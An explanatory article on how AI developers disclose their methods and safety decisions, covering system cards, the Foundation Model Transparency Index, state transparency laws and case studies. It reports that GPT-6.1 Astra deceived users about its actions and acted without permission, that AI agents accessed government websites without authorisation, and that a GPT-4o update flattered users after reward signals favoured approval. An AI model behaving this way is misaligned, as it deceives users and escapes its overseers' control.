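# Transparency by AI developers about methods and internal ethical debate, and its effect on public perception

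## AI developers, their public documents and the question of motive

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and decide when and how to release them. They publish a great deal about how their models perform and much less about how their own staff argued over safety, ethics and money before acting. Disclosure means publishing information that outsiders could not otherwise get. Many people suspect these companies of acting for profit whatever they say about safety, and those who want more disclosure often hope it will raise public trust. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what a company discloses and which change in public attitudes is meant.

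### From training to release

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developer tunes by running the model over huge amounts of data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Further training turns the raw model into an assistant whose behaviour is meant to match a written statement of values, which Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Staff test successive versions along the way. Outside evaluators also test some of them, and their findings inform the decision to launch.

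OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, divides a model's development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Before release, it uses the model internally, where it tests and monitors it. It adds protections against misuse when outsiders get access.

Someone has to make ethical choices at each of these stages, starting with what to train the model to do. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a more intelligent model does not remove that choice, because intelligence alone cannot settle which trade-offs between values are right. Testing also involves choices. For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic reserves the right to skip its most laborious investigations, including uplift trials, which measure how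 much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Skipping them is sensible if the company has predicted the results correctly.

Developers also have to decide whether to release a model at all. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

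A developer also chooses its customers. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, with identical weights but different restrictions. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that want fewer restrictions must apply for Mythos and pass a vetting process, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

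Safeguards cost money because they use resources that could go to paying customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Delaying a release also costs money. When Anthropic launched an earlier version of Fable in June 2026, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", and had therefore set the safeguards to err on the side of caution. They would sometimes stop harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic accepted this inconvenience to users in exchange for an earlier launch, but the post doesn't explain how it weighed the two.

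### What the public can read

The most detailed public document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card of September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages, and a good part of it is unflattering to the model. The company raised its rating of the risk that the model's own misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. It also reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Because a card covers one model, Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report that covers all its models and explains how its protections relate to the dangers it foresees.

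A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules, written in advance, on which risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Readers can therefore see that leadership has the power to overrule the advisers, but rules written in advance cannot show whether it has ever done so.

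Developers can rewrite these rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI began revising its framework in August 2026, when a model called Astra had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to meet the threshold.

Not all of this publishing is voluntary, because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act now affect what developers document. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with those requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the same purpose. Readers who want to infer something about a company's character from its openness first need to know which documents it had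 to produce.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also described the purpose of their openness differently. *Transparency in AI Lab Governance* (Nallagundla, 2025) compared the frameworks the two companies had in force in 2025. OpenAI promised to release results to "facilitate public awareness" of what frontier models can do. Anthropic wrote of enabling "examination of our actions". Examination requires more disclosure than awareness does, because nobody can properly examine a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

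A third kind of document states how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave" in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Outsiders can use such a document to tell a fault from a policy, for example by checking whether OpenAI meant its chatbot to refuse a request. OpenAI says that the Spec is partly a target, usually set between the present and three months ahead, and that its models do not fully live up to it. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI also pointed to a commitment that bears directly on the profit motive: it intends to optimise its models' answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the product that doesn't benefit the user.

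Blog posts are the easiest of these documents for ordinary readers to follow, but they are also where explanation is hardest to tell from advertising. The launch post for Fable 5, for example, explains why the safeguards exist, praises the model and lists its prices. Some posts are closer to argument. *Path to Astra* gives OpenAI's reasons for the risk rating and describes the safeguards the rating calls for.

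Company filings are written for a different audience, investors deciding whether to buy shares. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, on Form S-1. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which a company may do before making the filing public. Filings are useful for examining motive because the company is addressing people who want to hear about returns.

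### Facts, reasons and arguments

These documents contain different kinds of information, as the case of the shelved OpenAI model shows. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people or systems at a high rate, which is information about the system. This behaviour was also the company's reason for holding the model back, which is information about a decision. The public learned both from Jain on the day the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news. An account of the internal debate would add a third kind, showing whether anyone wanted to launch in October anyway, what they said in favour, whether a competitor's plans came up, and how close the decision was.

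A reason can be true and still leave out most of what happened. Companies usually have several reasons for what they do, and the one they announce will tend to be the one that sounds best. The argument is where the others would show up, if people voiced them. (They may not have. In a firm where everybody knows the sales target, nobody needs to mention it.)

Developers have promised considerable openness about facts and reasons. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asked the public for its hardest questions about AI, and promised to report the specific actions it takes in response and to be clear about where it might fall short of its goals. These promises cover the company's conduct but not disagreements among its staff.

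OpenAI has come closer to disclosing the internal debate over its Model Spec. "We want to bring these internal discussions to the public," Laurentia Romaniuk of its model behaviour team said in a 2025 interview carried by Techyes. The company has since explained that anyone at OpenAI may comment on the Spec or propose a change, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. OpenAI adds that people can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. Its account leaves out the occasions when they did not and who gave way, which an outsider would want to know.

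### Knowledge, perceived motive and trust

Arguments for openness usually do not distinguish between its possible effects. *Building trust in AI*, a typical article about Anthropic's transparency work on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that one benefit of transparency is that it "builds and maintains public trust" by creating accountability. Transparency may do this, but several things have to happen before it leads to trust.

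People first have to learn something from what a developer publishes, and publication alone does not guarantee this. The same article acknowledges that standard model cards, the technical summaries that accompany a model, often fail to convey the main points to non-specialists, which is why Anthropic wrote a simplified version.

What people learn may then change the motive they attribute to the company. A company acts from a profit motive when it aims to make money for itself, its investors or its staff. A perceived motive is the reason an observer believes the company had, and observers of the same act can disagree about it. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Behold Mythos!* that when Anthropic split its model into a restricted version and a less restricted one, some people saw the emphasis on danger as a way to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology.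 DeepLearning.AI thought the split was reasonable while security teams continued their work, but it objected to another restriction, which made the public version worse at helping developers build technology that might compete with Anthropic's.

Trust may also change, and not necessarily in the way the company hoped. Suppose a developer releases a medical chatbot and announces that it has tested the product extensively. A nurse who uses the chatbot has no particular view of the company and trusts it well enough. Later the company publishes the minutes of the meeting that set the release date. The safety team had asked for six more weeks, the head of sales had replied that a contract with a hospital group would lapse at the end of the month, and the chief executive had sided with sales. The nurse now understands the company much better and could make a fair guess at what it will do the next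 time a deadline conflicts with a safety test. She also believes that money decided the launch, and she trusts the company less.

Her colleague reads the same minutes. He had assumed that nobody in such companies raises safety, so he is surprised that the safety team got a hearing and nearly won. He still thinks the company decided on the basis of money, but he trusts it slightly more than he did. Both readers have learned something from the disclosure and both blame profit, but her trust has fallen and his has risen. A survey that measured only trust might average the two changes and record no effect.

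It would be a mistake to count the nurse's reaction as a failure, because people can trust a company that doesn't deserve it. If the company really does put contracts ahead of tests, her earlier trust was misplaced and the minutes corrected it. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of Anthropic asks the company's employees to check their own trust in a similar way, by considering how likely they would be to see the evidence they have seen if Anthropic were being truthful with them about its nature. The question is useful to both admirers and critics, since evidence that would look the same whether or not Anthropic was truthful shouldn't change anyone's mind.

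Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described public hostility to AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust", in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced. Amodei thinks ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to take advantage of them, and that marketing will not change their minds. He proposes to address this with results, such as curing cancer. Such results might well win people over, but they would be weak evidence of motive, because a company that cared only about money would also be glad to sell a cure for cancer.

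### Whether profit explains what they do

Would people who saw the internal debate still think that profit explains what these companies do, and would they be right? Researchers could answer the first question by showing people such debates and measuring what they believe afterwards. The second is about the companies' actual motives, which people could misjudge because a company might stage a convincing debate or publish an honest one that convinces nobody.

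No one disputes that money is among AI developers' motives. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated mission. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's leaders write that they look at AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses", and they defend the commercial one on the ground that competition drives progress and gives people choice. But profit explains a decision only to the extent that the company would have decided differently had there been no money in it.

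Outsiders can seldom apply that test by looking only at the decision. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but it could also embarrass the company and drive customers away. A developer that cared about safety would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but one that cared only about revenue might have done the same. Any evidence that could distinguish the two motives in such a case is likely to be in what people inside the company said to each other before they decided.

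## What developers could disclose about their systems and training

A developer could publish a model's whole technical record, from its training data to the harm it did after release, without revealing anything about the developer's internal debates. Most publish only part of that record. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a group of university researchers, has scored companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and IBM.

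### What an outsider could check

A full list of training data would let a novelist find out whether a company had used her books. It would also help researchers judge the company's test results, because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without the skill being tested. No company on the Index adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for describing the data itself, such as its size or the languages in it. Only IBM names the sources it licenses, although journalists have reported many licensing deals. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives only broad kinds of source, which wouldn't tell the novelist whether her books were used. Copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, give companies a reason to be vague.

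People produce some of the training data by writing example answers or judging the model's answers. If companies published what they pay these workers and where the workers live, labour groups could compare the pay with local wages. Publishing the workers' written instructions would show which answers the company told them to prefer. The Index has twelve questions about how companies obtain data, including several on this labour, and the average company scored 31%. OpenAI scored one point out of twelve. In 2024 Meta disclosed its instructions for creating data, but in 2025 it did not.

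Figures for computing power and energy would let outsiders estimate what a model cost to build and how much pollution it caused. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclose how much computing power they used, and only they give a total cost ($10 million for IBM's model and $7–8 million for Writer's). The developers whose models probably took the most computing power, by outside estimates, disclose the least about it. Ten companies publish nothing on the environmental effects of building their models. Meta reports that training Llama 4 emitted an estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases or none, depending on whether its purchases of renewable energy are counted.

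A model's size, architecture and other design details mostly interest other engineers. More people have reason to care whether a company derived its model from somebody else's, and seven companies disclose this. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for information about the model itself. Five companies release their weights, so anyone can run and study the model. But a company can release weights without being open about how it made the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release theirs, and all three finished in the bottom half of the Index.

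Developers publish test results more readily, because good results help sell the product. Twelve of the 13 report how capable their model is, though only AI21 Labs and IBM provide the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Results on risk are rarer, perhaps because they could be used in lawsuits against the developers. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

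A report on a model's dangers is less useful if it comes out after people have relied on the model for weeks. In 2025 Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 very late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the Index team, notes that this drew scrutiny from British lawmakers because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

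Companies list their safeguards more often than they show that the safeguards work. Eight describe the safeguards they build into the model during training, and five explain which risk each one addresses. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish tests of how well these safeguards work, and outsiders lack what they would need to repeat those tests.

After release, a company can see what people do with its model. If it published how many people ask for medical advice, a health ministry could decide whether the answers need checking. No company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Anthropic has done the most to describe the kinds of use, with an analysis of a million consumer conversations and another of the economic tasks people give Claude. IBM and Writer say they lack much of this information because their business customers hold it.

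Measurements of actual harm are the hardest information to find. Risk tests before release are forecasts, which outsiders could check only against a count of later harms, such as frauds that used the model or users whose mental health got worse. The Index covers whether companies disclose security incidents and misuse, and how often they enforce their usage rules. It also includes a question about the model's benefits, but none about its total harm. As a result, it misses some disclosures. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has published significantly more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health, which none of their questions cover.

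### How the Index works

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Thirty-four cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. A company's score is the number of points it earns, so disclosing how much water the training used counts as much as disclosing the results of risk tests.

To earn a point, a company must provide the specific information the indicator requires. In earlier editions, a company could earn one with an uninformative description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that lacks a figure can still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

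The researchers ask each company to write its own report, indicator by indicator, which can include previously unpublished facts. Seven companies did so in 2025. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the reports themselves from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its provisional score and could dispute it or disclose more. This step raised scores by almost ten points on average, so the final score partly reflects how much work a company was willing to put in.

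### The December 2025 scores

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in May 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
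| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | 14 | Index team |

According to Stanford HAI, the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the resulting effect on society. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources, but 4 of the 5 points for safeguards. The two companies therefore disclose quite a lot about how they try to make a model safe, but almost nothing about the resources they used to build it.

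Much of the fall in the average score from 58 to 40.69 comes from changes to the Index rather than from companies becoming less open. The researchers scored four companies for the first time, which averaged under 22 points. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49. Large rises at IBM and Writer partly offset falls at the other seven.

Even the six points are hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones, and only 9 stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made several of them stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores, since the reports the Index team wrote scored about half as much on average as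 the ones companies wrote.

Individual answers are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Neither company disclosed this information for its 2025 model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

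The December 2025 edition is still the latest, so the Index has no scores for 2026 models. A newer project, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers some of them, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. It turns developers' model cards into trading cards that readers can use to compare the safety evidence for different models and find gaps in the reporting.

### Scoring one system card

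The researchers scored OpenAI on o3, a model from 2025, and three indicators show how its system card did. OpenAI earns the point on one of them because it tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release.

Another criterion is whether a developer releases the code and prompts that would allow outsiders to repeat those risk tests. Only IBM provides them. OpenAI's card gets no points on this criterion, and its readers have to trust the results OpenAI reports.

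A third indicator is how the developer enforces its usage policy. According to the card for GPT-4, an earlier model, OpenAI used human reviewers and automated systems to find misuse, and warned, suspended or banned people who repeatedly broke the rules. The o3 card contains little about enforcement beyond a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image if the request may violate policy. The card would fail on this indicator as well, because it describes one safeguard rather than a method of enforcement.

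One point out of three is a fair result by the Index's rules, but the two failures mean different things. Without the code, nobody outside can verify the risk results. The missing account of enforcement is a loss to readers, but it is no evidence that OpenAI stopped banning people. The Index measures what a company publishes, and a company can behave well without writing it down. (In the actual Index, OpenAI could also earn points from its other documents.)

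### What the law requires

By October 2026 three American states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted transparency laws for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four duties for developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before making a new frontier model available, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that doesn't comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

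New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law. The act's text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day of its release. The report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe and justify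 what they removed.

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives readers a little more reason to believe what a system card says. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish a justification within 30 days. This is the closest the act's transparency rules come to requiring a company to explain a decision in public.

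The public will not see everything that companies report. Under the RAISE Act, a developer has 72 hours to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2028, a state office will give the governor and legislative leaders an annual summary with anonymised totals. Large developers must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

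Companies that break New York's RAISE Act face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). On 17 November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to IRMI. A proposed second version would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

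The RAISE Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which models qualify, because most developers do not disclose how much computation they used. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave one patient dangerous advice would fall far below that threshold. The act does not require companies to publish anything about their training data, their data workers' pay or their energy use.

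The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026. Wan and colleagues observe that the act otherwise requires little public disclosure. Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply. By the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Index had signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had not signed. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the documents they prepare for regulators, but does not require it. Wan and colleagues expected the compulsory data summaries to raise scores in the next edition of the Index.

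Legal protection for staff matters because employees may know about a danger that their company has left out of its reports. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the text of SB 53, adds a chapter on this to the state's Labor Code. The chapter covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has broken the law, they may report it to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. The chapter doesn't cover reports to newspapers. None of the RAISE Act's ten section headings mentions protection for staff.

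Federal law could still pre-empt, or override, the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order to this end on 11 December 2025. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) reports that the order's stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". King & Spalding's *New State AI Laws are Effective on January 1, 2026* (2025) warned that the order cast doubt on whether states could enforce their AI laws, but California's took effect on schedule three weeks later.

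Congress has considered going further by overriding state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have suspended them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden them, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

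Supporters of these laws expect them to increase trust as well as safety. The New York act includes a finding that public trust in AI would "significantly benefit" from access to information, and the California governor's office said in a press release that SB 53 "builds public trust". The New York legislators offered no evidence for their finding. It is unclear why a summary of catastrophic risks would reassure someone who complains that the company cares only about money.

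### Facts without reasons

IBM publishes nearly everything the Index covers, including what its model cost and how much water the training used. Its reason may be commercial, since it advertises to customers that "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust". The three highest scorers on the Index all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want to know more before they buy because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. A company with IBM's customers might therefore publish as much as IBM does even if it cared only about revenue.

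The same problem arises with the decisions that worry people most. None of the 100 indicators covers why a company released a model when it did, or whether anyone objected. Two come fairly close, covering how the company divides its computing power among its teams and what level of risk it would consider unacceptable. If a developer disclosed both in full and published all its test results, readers might learn that safety research received 5% of the computing power and that the model scored just below the level at which the company would have held it back. They still wouldn't know whether the safety team had asked for twice as much, or whether anyone had argued for waiting because the score was so close to the limit.

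## What developers could disclose about safety decisions and internal disagreement

A developer can explain a safety decision at four levels. Outcome disclosure states what the company decided. Rationale disclosure adds the reasons. Process disclosure describes how the company reached the decision, including who took part and what options they considered. Dissent disclosure publishes objections from people inside the company.

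The distinction between transparency in rationale and transparency in process comes from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2009) asks how much voters need to see of what their representatives do. With transparency in rationale, representatives give their reasons and the facts behind them. With transparency in process, outsiders can watch the discussion or read a detailed record of it. Mansbridge thought transparency in rationale was often enough, but only where voters have selected representatives who already share their goals and can therefore rely on explanation and discussion. Voters who presume that a representative's interests conflict with theirs need to monitor and punish that representative.

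This condition matters for AI developers because the public did not select them and people disagree about whether they share the public's goals. Someone who thinks a company cares only about money has little reason to accept its stated reasons, since such a company would also try to give good ones. Explaining decisions therefore works best on readers who already trust the company.

Mansbridge's distinction needs two more levels here, outcome and dissent. Outcome disclosure covers the many announcements in which companies give no reasons. Dissent needs its own level because a company can publish its process without revealing who objected or why. For example, minutes could record that a committee discussed a launch for two hours and approved it, but leave out everything the opponents said. Judges deliberate in private and then publish their disagreements, and a company could likewise publish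 objections without opening its meetings.

### An invented release at each level

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps people fill in their tax returns. Six weeks before the filing deadline, it releases a new version, although two of its testers objected.

If the company discloses only the outcome, it announces that the new version is available and has passed its safety tests. Readers don't learn how much weight the company gave to revenue, or even that the choice was difficult.

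At the level of rationale, the company explains that the new version makes a third fewer arithmetic mistakes and that it wanted customers to have it before the deadline. Both statements are true, but the company also sells most of its subscriptions in the weeks before the deadline. A reader may suspect that sales influenced the decision but can't tell from the stated reasons, because an early launch benefits both customers and sales.

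At the level of process, the company publishes an account of the meeting. Five people considered releasing the new version immediately, releasing it without the feature that suggests deductions, or waiting three weeks. The finance department estimated that waiting would cost $40 million in sales and switching off the feature would cost $5 million. The head of product chose to release everything immediately. Readers learn that the group discussed revenue and how much was at stake, but not why anyone wanted the feature off.

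The chatbot approved an illegal deduction in 12 of 200 trial returns when the user pressed it to, according to the testers' memo. The testers asked the company to switch off the feature until engineers had fixed it, rather than asking for a delay. The company therefore turned down a $5 million remedy for a fault that appeared in 6% of the trials. A reader can judge its priorities far better from these details than from the $40 million figure.

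Even this does not prove that revenue was the deciding reason. Suppose the head of product had replied that, without the feature, customers would guess at their deductions and get more of them wrong. If she had good evidence for this, someone with no interest in revenue might have made the same choice. Publishing the objection without her reply could therefore mislead readers about as badly as omitting the objection.

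### OpenAI's account of the flattering update

The fullest real example concerns OpenAI's mistaken release of an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

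OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects and that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users, and it listed some remedies. The second, much longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described how the company had decided to launch.

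Part of the explanation was technical. In one stage of training, OpenAI has the model answer prompts, scores the answers using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believed that several changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

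OpenAI's explanation also described a conflict between its testers' impressions and its test results. Before a launch, the company asks experienced staff to spend time talking to the model, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, so it had to decide whether to hold the update back based on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because the users in the trial had liked the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

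This account covers the outcome and rationale, a good part of the process, and a little of the dissent. It gave enough detail for an outsider to identify the failure. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers, a conclusion that would have been hard to reach from the earlier post.

The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI did not publish their comments, so readers have only the company's paraphrase. OpenAI also did not say how many testers had doubts, whether any of them asked for a delay, or who made the final decision.

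The account also doesn't mention revenue, though revenue may still have played a part. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. A model that people like and use more may be better for them, but it is probably also better for sales. "Users liked it" could therefore be a reason about users' welfare or about money, and in this case the two diverged because users liked something that could harm them. The company has since committed to optimising answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue. A fuller account of the April decision would have shown whether anyone made that distinction at the time.

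The account was also useful because OpenAI made promises in it that outsiders could check later. At the time, the company used its tests for deception mostly to track progress and seldom to stop a launch. It promised to start treating deception and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good.

### OpenAI's explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

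Sixteen months later, OpenAI blocked the launch of a new model, partly because of deception. The launch had been days or weeks away. The *Wall Street Journal* story that broke the news, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave fairly specific details of how GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor on deception and overreach. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI was also giving up capability, since the model, according to Zeff, was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry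 faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, added that the model had become more persistent, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

These statements give reasons for the decision but reveal little about how it was made, beyond a reference to the researchers. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the coverage gives neither its test scores nor the required scores, so a reader cannot tell whether it failed narrowly or badly. The coverage also omits who made the decision and what the company expected to lose by it.

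It was also a little unclear whether OpenAI had cancelled the release or delayed it. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release and would concentrate on making future models safer, and Kanchwala (2026) described a cancellation in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. NPR's headline described a delay, and CBS News' headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), could mean either. The difference matters for judging motive, because a company usually gives up less by delaying a model than by cancelling it.

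OpenAI had reasons other than safety to be cautious at the time. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. NPR reported that, on the day after the announcement, AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to address the company's annual conference for software developers. A badly behaved model would have been embarrassing that week. This doesn't show that embarrassment drove the decision, and only a record of the discussion could show how much it mattered.

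OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite staff doubts, then promised to give such doubts more weight. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra when staff had doubts about it, which is some evidence that it kept its promise. But these are only two cases, and nobody outside the company knows how many other launches staff objected to.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment

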